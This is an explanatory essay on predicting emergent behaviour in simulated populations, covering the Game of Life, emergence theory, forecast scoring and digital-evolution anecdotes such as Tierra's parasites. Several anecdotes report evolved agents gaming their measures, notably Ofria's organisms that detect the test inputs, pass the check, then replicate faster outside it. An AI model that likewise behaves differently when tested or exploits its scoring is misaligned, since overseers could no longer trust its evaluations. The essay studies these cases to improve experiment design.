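# How well experimenters predict emergent behaviour in simulated agent populations

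## Why can a program surprise the person who wrote it?

A simulated agent population is a collection of programs or controllers that act, interact and often adapt inside one computer model. Researchers build these populations to study evolution, design robots, train game-playing software and, more recently, imitate groups of people. They write the model's rules themselves, yet they repeatedly report that the population did something nobody had expected. Researchers could not have predicted some of these outcomes by thought alone, but a careful colleague might have guessed others. The difference matters for forecasting AI systems, especially frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time), whose developers want to know what a system will do before they train or release it.

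Digital evolution copies the logic of natural selection into software. A program copies a population of digital genomes with random changes and lets some leave more copies than others. In engineering work, the experimenter usually writes a fitness function, an automatic measure that decides which individuals reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a legged robot whose controller is scored on how far the robot walks before it falls. Other systems have no target. In these, digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and whatever copies itself persists.

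Evolutionary robotics applies the same procedure to robots' controllers, and sometimes to their bodies. Most of the evolution usually happens in a physics simulator, and the researcher may then load a winning controller onto a real robot.

A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error within its own lifetime. It takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. When several learn together, each one's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too.

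The newest kind of agent runs on a large language model, a network trained to continue text. The model receives a description of a situation and writes what the agent says or does next. Experimenters place many such agents in a simulated town, market or online forum, often giving each one a short biography or a goal.

### Emergence and surprise

Lehman and colleagues define surprise broadly, as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, whether that expectation came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Surprise in this sense depends on the observer, so two people can watch the same run and only one of them be surprised. Either may later misremember whether they were surprised, since people tend to judge an event more predictable once they know it happened (hindsight bias).

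Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the whole population that no rule of the model states directly. The word has a reputation for vagueness, and some researchers have tried to pin it down by building surprise into it. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test with three conditions:

1. Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
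2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the global behaviour of the running system, in a different language L2.
3. Surprise: the causal link between the L1 interactions and the L2 behaviour is not obvious to that observer.

They tried the test on four cases, including simulated wasps, Langton's ant and a wall-following robot. The wasps pass because they place each brick by looking up the nearby arrangement in a table, yet build nests with a large-scale architecture. Langton's ant also passes. It walks on a grid, repaints each cell it lands on and turns left or right depending on the colour it found there. Over tens of thousands of moves it produces a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction. The robot fails because anyone who knows its two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, can work out that it will follow walls.

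Simulated flocking is an awkward case for a test of emergence that requires surprise. Each bird steers to avoid crowding its neighbours, to match their heading and to stay near them, and the flock parts around an obstacle and closes again behind it. Ronald and colleagues judged that flocking would clearly have passed in 1987, when the technique was new, but that it was a doubtful pass by the time they wrote, because wide use in computer graphics had removed the surprise. The simulated birds had not changed. For the study of prediction, it is more convenient to separate emergence from surprise, so that flocking still counts as emergent even though it no longer surprises people who work with it.

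The design condition also fits some populations better than others. The wasps' programmer wrote the lookup table. The programmer of a reinforcement learner writes a reward and a training procedure, and training produces the local behaviour. With language-model agents, the experimenter may have written little more than the prompts. Across these three cases, the experimenter's knowledge of the rules covers less and less of what the agents do, even before they interact.

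Ronald and colleagues also briefly suggest that researchers who think of emergence as a departure from the observer's model should record their expectations beforehand. Without such a record, nobody can check a report of surprise. They also quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wondered whether designers are surprised because they analysed the building blocks inadequately or "because of something else". Systems with rules so short that hardly anyone could have misunderstood them are a good place to look for that other cause.

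### Conway's conjecture

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by one fixed rule. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours and otherwise stays dead.

The Cambridge mathematician John Conway and his colleagues arrived at the rules of Life after about two years of tinkering during tea and coffee breaks, according to an interview with Conway reported in *Games, Life and the Game of Life* (Thomas, 2002). Gardner writes in *The Game of Life, Part I* that Conway wanted no starting pattern with a simple proof of unlimited growth, some patterns that apparently did grow without limit, and simple patterns that changed for a long time before they settled. He therefore picked the rules because their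 results were hard to foresee. This makes Life a very good example of simulations that are hard to predict, but a poor guide to simulations in general.

Martin Gardner introduced the game to the public in his *Scientific American* column of October 1970. He reported Conway's conjecture that no finite pattern can grow without limit, and Conway's offer of $50 to the first person to prove or disprove it before the end of the year. Gardner also described two kinds of pattern that would disprove the conjecture. A "gun" stays in place and repeatedly shoots out moving objects, and a "puffer train" moves and leaves a trail behind it.

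Bill Gosper, who belonged to a group in the Artificial Intelligence Project at MIT, answered within weeks with a telegram giving Gardner the coordinates of a starting pattern. Gardner could not tell whether it worked, so he asked Wainwright, a reader with access to an IBM mainframe. In *Conway's Game of Life*, Wainwright (2010) recalls that he ran the pattern for several dozen generations around the middle of November and confirmed that Gosper had found a gun.

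A few dozen generations can refute a claim about unlimited growth because the gun is periodic. Every 30 steps it returns to its original shape and releases a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels one cell diagonally every four steps. The glider moves off into empty space and never comes back, so the next 30 steps must repeat the last 30, with one more glider on the board. If the population is P at some point in the cycle, it is P + 5n after n further cycles. That makes 500 extra cells after 3,000 steps, and the population keeps growing without limit. Finding the gun took a computer and a good deal of play, but once it is known, simple arithmetic is enough to predict its future indefinitely.

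Conway's published conjecture was wrong, but he told Thomas that his group had already built nearly everything they needed to show that Life can carry out any computation. They lacked only a source of gliders, so "I sort of advertised for it". Life Lexicon's *Infinite growth*, an entry in an online glossary of the game, also reports his later explanation that he had always expected someone to disprove the conjecture. These recollections came long afterwards, and people do revise their past opinions in hindsight. Still, they fit his design aims and a column that told readers what a counterexample would look like. He probably published the conjecture more to attract a counterexample than as a sincere forecast, so published statements are not always reliable records of belief.

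The episode also shows the difference between predicting a kind of outcome (a class prediction) and predicting a particular outcome (an instance prediction). The column correctly predicted the class, a gun or a puffer train, before anyone had found an example. No one had predicted the instance, the arrangement of 36 cells recorded in LifeWiki's *Gosper glider gun*, or they would have claimed the prize. Much smaller counterexamples existed all along. Life Lexicon dates the first ten-cell pattern with unlimited growth to 1997, when two enthusiasts also showed that no smaller one exists.

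### Why the rules do not give the outcome

When Gardner's column appeared, Conway had followed one five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 steps and did not know how it would end. Readers with computers soon found that it settles into stable and blinking debris after 1,103 steps, with six gliders moving outward. Nobody has a formula that predicts the R pentomino the way one predicts a lone glider. The glider also has five cells, but anyone can calculate that after a million steps it will be 250,000 cells away along the diagonal.

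The philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition on this contrast. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale dynamics and external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions include the starting state and, in a system with randomness, every chance event along the way. Bedau means the need for simulation to be a fact about the system, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Even someone who could calculate at unlimited speed would still have to go through the steps.

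This means emergence is not mysterious, because every weakly emergent state follows from the rules. It also makes emergence independent of the observer, unlike the test of Ronald and colleagues. But it is hard to show that a given state qualifies. Bedau can say only that, as far as anyone knows, there is no way to find out what the R pentomino does except by running the simulation, which does not prove that no shortcut exists.

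Undecidability does have a proof, which goes back to Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether any given program stops on a given input. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs for ever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

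The glider gun made it possible to extend this result to Life. Streams of gliders can serve as signals and their collisions as logic gates, so a large enough pattern can work as a general-purpose computer. Thomas reports that Conway's group and the MIT group both showed this within two weeks of the gun's discovery. A method for determining whether any given Life pattern ever settles down would therefore also solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

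Undecidability cannot explain why a researcher misjudged what her robots would do in an afternoon, though Lehman and colleagues come close to saying it does when they write that for many programs no one can predict the outcome without running them. The theorem concerns all patterns together and unlimited time, but real experiments stop after a fixed number of steps, so their outcomes can be decided by running them.

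The amount of computation a forecast requires is a better explanation. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) observes that one can always calculate the behaviour of a physical system by simulating each step in its evolution. Some systems, such as the glider, can be predicted faster. Wolfram calls the rest "computationally irreducible", meaning that finding the state after a million steps takes about a million steps' worth of work. If a population is like that, an exact forecast takes as much computation as the experiment, and nobody can have it before the experiment. This idea is less secure than the halting theorem, though. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most complex-looking cellular automata are irreducible, and proofs for particular systems are rare.

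### What coarser questions recover

Irreducibility concerns exact answers, which people seldom need. In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked what happens when a forecaster ignores fine detail, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They studied the simplest cellular automata, which consist of a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

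Their method, coarse-graining, cuts the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block by one coarse cell, according to some summary P. The coarse row then needs a rule B of its own. The summary is valid only if, for every starting row x,

P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)),

where A^N means N steps of the original rule. Running the detailed system and then summarising has to give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the coarse system for one step.

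Rule 146 produces a seemingly random texture. A cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black; otherwise it turns white. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The resulting coarse system follows rule 128, in which a cell stays black only between two black neighbours, so black regions shrink. This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, and a long black run loses one cell at each end per step. A run of 99 black cells will be down to three after 48 steps, however unpredictable the texture around it is.

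Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. The count is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds that irreducible systems can be predictable at a coarse level. Rule 110 was, to their knowledge, the only one of the 256 proven irreducible. *Prediction* (2010) describes it as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" under the right coarse view, but in the original work that view captures only the fact that the block 01010 can be present at the start and never arises afterwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld call these coarse dynamics trivial. Rule 146 has an informative coarse description but no proof that it is irreducible. To show that an irreducible system can have an informative coarse description, they had to build one artificially, by pairing rule 110 with rule 128 in the same cells and then ignoring the half that follows rule 110.

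Two years later Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argued that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. Even if they are right, someone has to find that description, and it has to concern something the forecaster cares about. The number of possible summaries grows very rapidly with block size, reaching about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a better search and found 56 coarse-grainings that the earlier work had missed, all with blocks of five or six cells. They left open how to prove that the list is complete. If nobody knows a good summary of a population, that is therefore only mild evidence that none exists.

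Statistics offer another way to predict emergent behaviour. Bedau considers whether a random Life pattern will quickly spawn a glider, meaning one that appears within the first hundred steps and survives for at least twelve. In general, nobody can tell by looking at the pattern. But anyone can run many random patterns and count the results, which gives a simple law that a random pattern spawns a glider with probability k. Experimenters can then predict quite reliably how many of the next thousand patterns will spawn one, but not whether a particular pattern will.

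Theory can sometimes give the direction of a change as well. Bedau describes a model, devised by Norman Packard, in which simple agents look for food on a grid and pass on their foraging strategies with mutations. Earlier runs with fixed mutation rates had shown that the population did best at rates just below a transition, somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, above which the gene pool dissolved into random variety. Bedau and his colleagues reasoned that evolution must balance the memory of good strategies against the supply of new ones. If so, agents that could also inherit and mutate their own mutation rates should drift towards the transition. They did. The researchers then scrambled every foraging gene in the population at step 333,333, which made memory worthless and novelty valuable. The average mutation rate rose sharply, and it sank back as the agents relearned how to forage. No one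 could have derived the path of any single run, and the balance argument still gave its direction. (Bedau published the argument together with the results, so readers cannot see how firmly anyone held it beforehand.)

So the theoretical results rule out a general method for computing the exact outcome from any rules and any starting state with less work than the run itself. It may still be possible to predict frequencies over many runs, summaries that ignore detail, the direction of a change, or an approximate outcome. A surprise can also come from simple oversight, as when someone programs a robot to seek walls and avoid obstacles and is then astonished that it follows walls.

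### Scoring an expectation

To find out which of these an experimenter could have managed, we need expectations that can turn out wrong. Probabilities work well if the question specifies how many runs it covers. If some odd behaviour appears in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing it in the next run is 10%, but the chance of seeing it in at least one of twenty replicates (repeats of the same simulation with different random numbers) is 88%, since 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88. An experimenter who was thinking of the next run but reports on all twenty replicates will sound more surprised than she should be.

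The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Two hypothetical researchers are about to evolve simulated walkers, with distance travelled as the fitness function. The class question is whether the winner will cover distance by some means other than walking. This would be proxy exploitation, a high score on the measure without the behaviour the experimenter wanted. The instance question is whether it will do so through an error in how the simulator handles friction. Both researchers give the class question 90%, but on the instance question the cautious one says 20% and the bold one 80%. The winner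 does cover distance without walking, but not through a friction error. The cautious researcher scores (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025. The bold one scores (0.1² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% twice, although she gave the class question the same probability as her colleague. Two questions are far too few to separate skill from luck, and serious comparisons use dozens or hundreds.

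Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance occur. Calibration is a virtue, but a forecaster can have it while knowing very little about individual cases. Suppose nine in ten random Life patterns quickly produce a glider. A forecaster who says 90% for every pattern is perfectly calibrated, and her expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, but she can't say which patterns will fail to produce a glider quickly. To lower her score, she would have to run the patterns or find some feature of the starting patterns that distinguishes the ones that fail.

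## What did artificial-life and evolutionary-robotics researchers expect, and what happened?

Articles on digital evolution seldom record what the researchers expected. By convention they report only the final, successful experiment, and stories about the runs that went wrong travel by word of mouth. To record some of these stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so most of the expectations in the collection are first-hand, though often reported years after the event. Because the editors picked the best stories, the collection can't be used to estimate how often experiments surprise people.

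They sorted the anecdotes into four groups: fitness functions that rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended, bugs that evolution exploited, legitimate solutions that exceeded the experimenter's expectations, and outcomes that resemble those in nature. They think misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

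In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. To evolve movement on land, he scored each creature on its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike motion, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, turning their potential energy into speed. Some added a somersault and travelled further. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before he measured its speed.

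Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving because its centre of gravity was already high. So he switched to measuring the greatest height reached by whichever block started lowest, which gives a motionless tower almost no score. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better than before, and Krcah found out why only when he watched them. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which swung the foot (the block he was measuring) high into the air.

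Krcah's second measure ruled out the trick he had seen but still allowed a similar one. A tall body still stored energy that it could release by falling, and Sims, whose work Krcah was building on, had already had trouble with falling creatures.

Charles Ofria also had to repair his experiment twice. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. His organisms could speed up their own replication by performing computational tasks, and he wanted to remove that advantage to study robustness to mutation by itself. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Ofria expected replication rates to stay flat, but after a while they began to climb. He had been supplying the same inputs in every test, and some organisms had evolved to detect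 those inputs and stop replicating. They passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs organisms received outside the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the new organisms performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has an even chance of passing the test and can then benefit from the task in the main population. He finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. Instead, he tracked replication rates along each lineage during the run itself and deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

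Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune anticipated one such shortcut but missed another when they studied why neural networks lose old knowledge as they learn something new. Their simulated agents met a series of edible and poisonous objects, and received rewards or punishments for eating them. The researchers randomly reassigned which objects were edible in every generation, so that each agent would have to learn the answers in its lifetime rather than inherit them. To their surprise, high-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could do very well by reversing its last result, leaving an object alone if the previous one was food. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order.

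### Bugs, and a false alarm

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brings an aircraft to a smooth stop on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected evolution to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Because he had expected slower progress, he looked for an error. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. The evolved controllers were applying a force too large for the computer to store, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft or its pilot, so the controllers received a perfect score.

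Nick Cheney and his colleagues found a subtler fault in their simulator when they evolved soft robots. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved with only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed those cells back up, which added energy and made the creatures vibrate quickly across the ground. The team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

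After a few experiences like these, people come to suspect every result that looks too good. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn which of several input signals to pass on. Some evolved solutions had fewer rules than the task seemed to require. His team assumed they were exploiting a bug in the fitness calculation and tested one on every possible case, but it passed them all. The program was correct, and it needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

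### Solutions that experimenters had ruled out

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. Their algorithm looked for the fastest gait for each combination of what share of the time each foot touched the ground. In one combination, no foot ever touched the ground. The team thought no gait could do this, but the algorithm found one. In the video, the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. The team had overlooked that the robot could walk on other parts of its body, which their measure did not count.

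People outside the field have made the same sort of mistake with more confidence. In the 1990s, Peter Bentley asked professional designers about evolving useful objects. They told him that computers can't invent designs and that evolution could not find even a table among all the possible structures. Bentley wrote separate fitness functions for a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. His system started from random designs and evolved several working tables. Somebody built one and used it for nearly two decades.

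Sara Mitri and her colleagues studied groups of small wheeled robots that could affect each other by switching on a blue light. The robots earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison. Both were large red lights, and a robot could tell them apart only from close by. Under conditions that the researchers expected to favour altruism, the robots evolved to signal the location of food, as predicted. The researchers expected competing robots to keep their lights off, since a light near food helps rivals. Some robots lit up anyway, but drove behind the food, where others could not see them. In other runs, where robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to light up at the poison. The researchers correctly predicted the general outcome, that competition would reduce the useful information passing between robots, but not the specific behaviours that produced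 it.

In one of the anecdotes about resemblance to living nature, the experimenter was not surprised by a result and probably should have been. Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon had built a model of genome evolution called Aevol to study the order of genes, but their results on gene order did not hold up. Knibbe told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that the only clear signal was that genome size changed with the mutation rate, in both coding and noncoding DNA, and that this was surely trivial. Duret disagreed. Theory did predict the effect for coding DNA, because a population can't maintain a long set of genes if copying errors are too frequent, but no model had predicted it for noncoding DNA. Aevol had reproduced Drake's rule, the observation that microbes with higher mutation rates have smaller genomes.

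The noncoding effect could appear because Aevol included large rearrangements of the chromosome as well as single-letter mutations. The discovery led to a mathematical model in which the danger of large duplications and deletions limits genome size. Knibbe had the result in her data but lacked the theoretical expectation that would have made it look anomalous. A collection of experimenters' surprises will miss any such result if the corridor conversation never happens.

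### From the simulator to the robot

A physics simulator usually runs much faster than real time, so researchers can evolve many more generations in it than on a robot. But no simulator matches the physical world exactly, and a controller that depends on the mismatch will fail on a real robot. One way to avoid this is to evolve controllers on the robot itself.

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a physical chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. He wanted the circuit to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, as he had hoped. To understand how it worked, he disabled all the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, assuming that they had no effect. To his surprise, performance got worse, because some subtle electromagnetic coupling linked them to the rest.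 The circuit also worked only at the temperatures of his laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Using a real chip avoided the errors of a simulator, but it didn't ensure that the circuit would work on other chips or in other conditions.

The temperature in Thompson's laboratory, the order of food and poison in Ellefsen's experiment and the repeated inputs in Ofria's all stayed constant during selection, so solutions that depended on them were not penalised. Experimenters can make a rough forecast by listing what stays constant across all the tests and expecting the winning solution to rely on some of it. But they can't tell from the list which items it will rely on, and they may leave some out, as Thompson would probably have left out electromagnetic coupling.

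Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors. They wanted to know whether evolution would find a well-known design by Valentino Braitenberg, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side and the robot steers smoothly towards a light. Their robots did reach the light, but some backed into it and others approached by spinning in loops. The researchers later found that a very large part of the space of possible genomes produces spinning, while Braitenberg's design needs a delicate balance of connection strengths and takes up a tiny part. Spinning also worked at higher speeds and coped better with small hardware differences between robots. They could have estimated the size of both parts beforehand by testing random genomes, much as one can count gliders in random Life patterns.

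Cully's team responded differently to the gap between simulation and reality. They expected the transfer to a real robot to fail in some way they could not specify, so they designed an experiment that did not require them to predict how. They used the simulator to produce a large and varied set of gaits rather than a single best one, since a broken leg would make the simulated scores wrong. After damage, the walking robot tried a few of these gaits on real ground, using the results to choose which to try next, and in under two minutes it found one that worked.

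Drawing on their collection, Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to expect the fitness function to be wrong and revise it repeatedly, to look for exploits as an adversary would, and to watch the evolved behaviour instead of relying on the scores. They think experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, but that even these researchers get comical results when they start work with a new simulation.

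### Tierra's parasites

All these experimenters had a fitness function, and so a fairly definite idea of what they wanted. Thomas Ray, an ecologist who had spent years in the rain forests of Costa Rica, wanted evolution without a fitness function. He planned to write a computer program that copies itself, let errors occur in the copies, and see what natural selection produced.

Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, recalls taking the idea to researchers at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute in October 1989. Chris Langton, Doyne Farmer, Walter Fontana and Stephanie Forrest were all sceptical. They told him that computer languages are brittle and that changing a program at random would produce only junk. Only Steen Rasmussen had full faith in the approach. He was already experimenting with a "primordial soup" of machine instructions, hoping that self-replication would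 appear without anyone writing it.

Ray treated the objection as a design problem. He invented a virtual computer, Tierra, with a machine language meant to survive mutation. If a program reached a meaningless instruction, the computer skipped it. The language had only 32 instructions, and none of them contained a number. Ray (1991) points out in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that a language with ten basic operations can have about 10^11 different instructions once the numbers attached to them are counted, which gives random changes far more ways to go wrong. Tierran programs jumped to the nearest stretch of code that matched a short pattern, rather than to a numbered address. Ray took this idea from the way protein molecules fit together.

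The sceptics' forecast therefore did not really fail, because it concerned standard computer languages. Ray himself thought it was probably true of languages not designed to survive random changes. Partly because of the sceptics' warning, he built a language that was designed to survive them, so the forecast did not apply to it.

Tierra's memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray placed a single 80-instruction program in it, the ancestor, which measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory and copied itself there. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that had made many errors. Ray recalled expecting to spend years improving the virtual computer and writing more sophisticated organisms for it. The original article supports this, since it describes the ancestor as a minimal program he wrote for debugging, without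 designing in any specific evolutionary potential. The ancestor first ran freely on the night of 3 January 1990, and from then on Ray described the organisms that evolved instead of designing new ones.

A single-bit mutation was enough to create a parasite in Tierra. The ancestor's copying routine began with the pattern 1100, and the pattern 1110 marked the end of the whole program. A mutation in instruction 42 turned the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation searched for its own end, found the false marker and calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It then copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying routine. In most systems, the offspring could not have reproduced. But when a program in Tierra called a routine, the search for a matching pattern covered a few hundred instructions in each direction and could continue past the edge of the program's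 own memory. Tierra prevented programs from writing in one another's memory but let them read and run what was there. The short program could therefore reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, and it outcompeted the neighbour because it had less to copy.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions, which took less than half an hour on Ray's laptop. Hosts then evolved that the parasites could not use, and new parasites evolved that could use those hosts. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and overwrote the parasite's record of its own location and length, so from then on the parasite made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. The survivors were close relatives, and some became so dependent on their neighbours that they could replicate only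 in groups, until cheaters evolved that exploited the groups. Ray once switched off mutation to stop evolution, but evolution continued because faulty copying by parasites was mixing pieces of different programs.

Ray told the University of Delaware's magazine, the Messenger, that he "had no idea" Tierra would produce all these types. But he did want surprises in general, and his article says that synthetic life should evolve structures that its creator had neither designed in nor preconceived. Parasites met that expectation, but very many other outcomes would also satisfy an experimenter who hopes for something unforeseen.

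### The explosion that did not come

Ray also had a more ambitious hope, that Tierra would lead to a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution roughly 600 million years ago (by his dating) that produced most of the main types of animal. This time he expected more than he got. Ray later wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that the original Tierra goes through a long period of rich adaptation and then "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". The community of programs had arguably become more complex, but the individual programs generally had not. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

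Ray (1995) argued in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* that on a single computer, a short program that copies itself quickly beats any longer and cleverer one, so selection rewards nothing else. He therefore proposed to run Tierra across thousands of computers on the internet, using their idle processor time. Idle time would vary with the hour and with people's habits, so programs that could sense the changes and move would do better. Ray suggested that they might migrate around the planet every day to stay on its night side. He also expected selection for social behaviour, because programs that all rushed to the best machine would crowd one another out. He imagined organisms of many cells with something like a central nervous system, from which people could breed useful software as they had bred dogs and corn, but he called it an open question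 whether evolution could reach such complexity in a computer.

The first tests, in late 1996 and early 1997, used about 140 machines. Ray's earlier ancestor could only copy itself, but the new one started with two types of cell, one for reproduction and one for sensing conditions on other machines. He would count the experiment a success if evolution produced a third. Natural selection usually eliminated the sensory code within a day while it still contained bugs, but the code persisted once it worked. Ray (1998) reports that genes sometimes duplicated and the two copies then diverged, which biologists regard as an important step in the evolution of complex genomes. He also reports that programs evolved many different ways of choosing where to go. Later analysis showed that the sensory cells had divided their work between two groups, which raised the number of cell types from two to three.

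The result met Ray's own criterion for success, and he called it a first indication that the process could produce the right kind of complexity. But it only weakly supports his 1995 forecast. The ancestor could already sense its surroundings and choose a destination, so the experiment mostly showed that evolution would keep and vary these abilities. One extra cell type is also far less than a Cambrian explosion. In the introduction to *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, his report on the early tests, Ray left open whether digital evolution had not yet had enough space and time or whether computers are a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry.

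Part of his explanation can be tested more directly. Tierra can be set to give programs processor time in proportion to their length, so that long programs are no longer at a disadvantage. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of the organisms in a run with this size-neutral setting. They grew longer but not more complex. This is only one run, but it suggests that the advantage of short programs was not the only obstacle to complexity. Complexity also has to bring some benefit, as Ray recognised when he argued for a more varied environment.

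Ray's hope was common in the field. Standish reports that the biggest issue by far at the seventh Artificial Life conference was whether an artificial system could evolve new things endlessly, and that this question bore on about six of the 14 open problems the participants agreed on. Nearly two decades later, *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that the open-endedness of biological evolution was still out of reach, and that researchers did not understand its mechanisms well enough to engineer it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still calls open-endedness a fundamental challenge and notes that most artificial evolutionary systems plateau in complexity.

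It is harder to say exactly which prediction failed, because researchers disagree about what open-ended evolution is, as *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) recounts. Definitions usually require a system to keep creating either novelty or complexity. Ray wrote in 1991 that Tierra's organisms already showed open-ended evolution, but a few years later he was trying to get them out of permanent stasis. A forecast of endless novelty also can't be confirmed, since the system could always stop later. If it does stop, its designer may blame the size of the computer. Ray's criterion of a third cell type was much less exciting than a digital Cambrian explosion, but an experiment could show whether it had been met.

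Researchers once assumed that digital evolution would do better if it could also evolve its own mutation rate. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution instead turned mutation off. Most mutations do harm, so a lineage with fewer of them gains an immediate advantage but later cannot adapt. In the foraging model that Bedau described, by contrast, evolving mutation rates drifted towards a useful level. An experimenter relying on the argument from balance would have predicted the right direction in Bedau's model but the wrong one in the case Lehman and colleagues describe. Before using that argument, an experimenter needs to consider whether new variants bring benefits soon enough for selection to act on them.

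Researchers ran into a related problem in early work on evolving computer programs. They wanted fitter programs, but the programs kept getting longer and filling with code that did nothing. This useless code made a program's offspring more likely to work, because a random change was more likely to hit something that didn't matter. The programs eventually grew so large that evaluating them made the experiments extremely slow.

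### Replicators from random code

Rasmussen hoped that self-replication would emerge from a soup that contained no replicator, and his hope has been fulfilled more than Ray's. By 1998 Pargellis had studied this emergence in a derivative of Tierra, and recent work makes it look almost routine, at least in suitable languages.

In *Computational Life* (2024), researchers filled soups with random programs, let the programs interact, and watched for self-replicators. They ran one soup, which used a version of the programming language Forth, 1,000 times. Replicators emerged much faster and more consistently than in an earlier soup with a different language. The researchers write that this "could be expected" because a replicator in Forth is relatively simple. A single byte can copy itself, and programs that copy whole tapes then build on it.

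They made this remark after seeing the results, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. A byte has 256 possible values, so the chance of finding a particular one-byte replicator at a given place in random code is 1 in 256. For a particular ten-byte sequence, it is 1 in 256^10, or about 1 in 10^24. The odds in a real soup are better, since more than one sequence may work and partial copying can help, but anyone could have used the comparison to predict which language would produce replicators sooner. It would have been less useful for predicting what happened after they appeared. On a two-dimensional grid, one replicator quickly took over the entire space. The population later split into several slightly different replicators that kept competing, with no single winner even after a long time.

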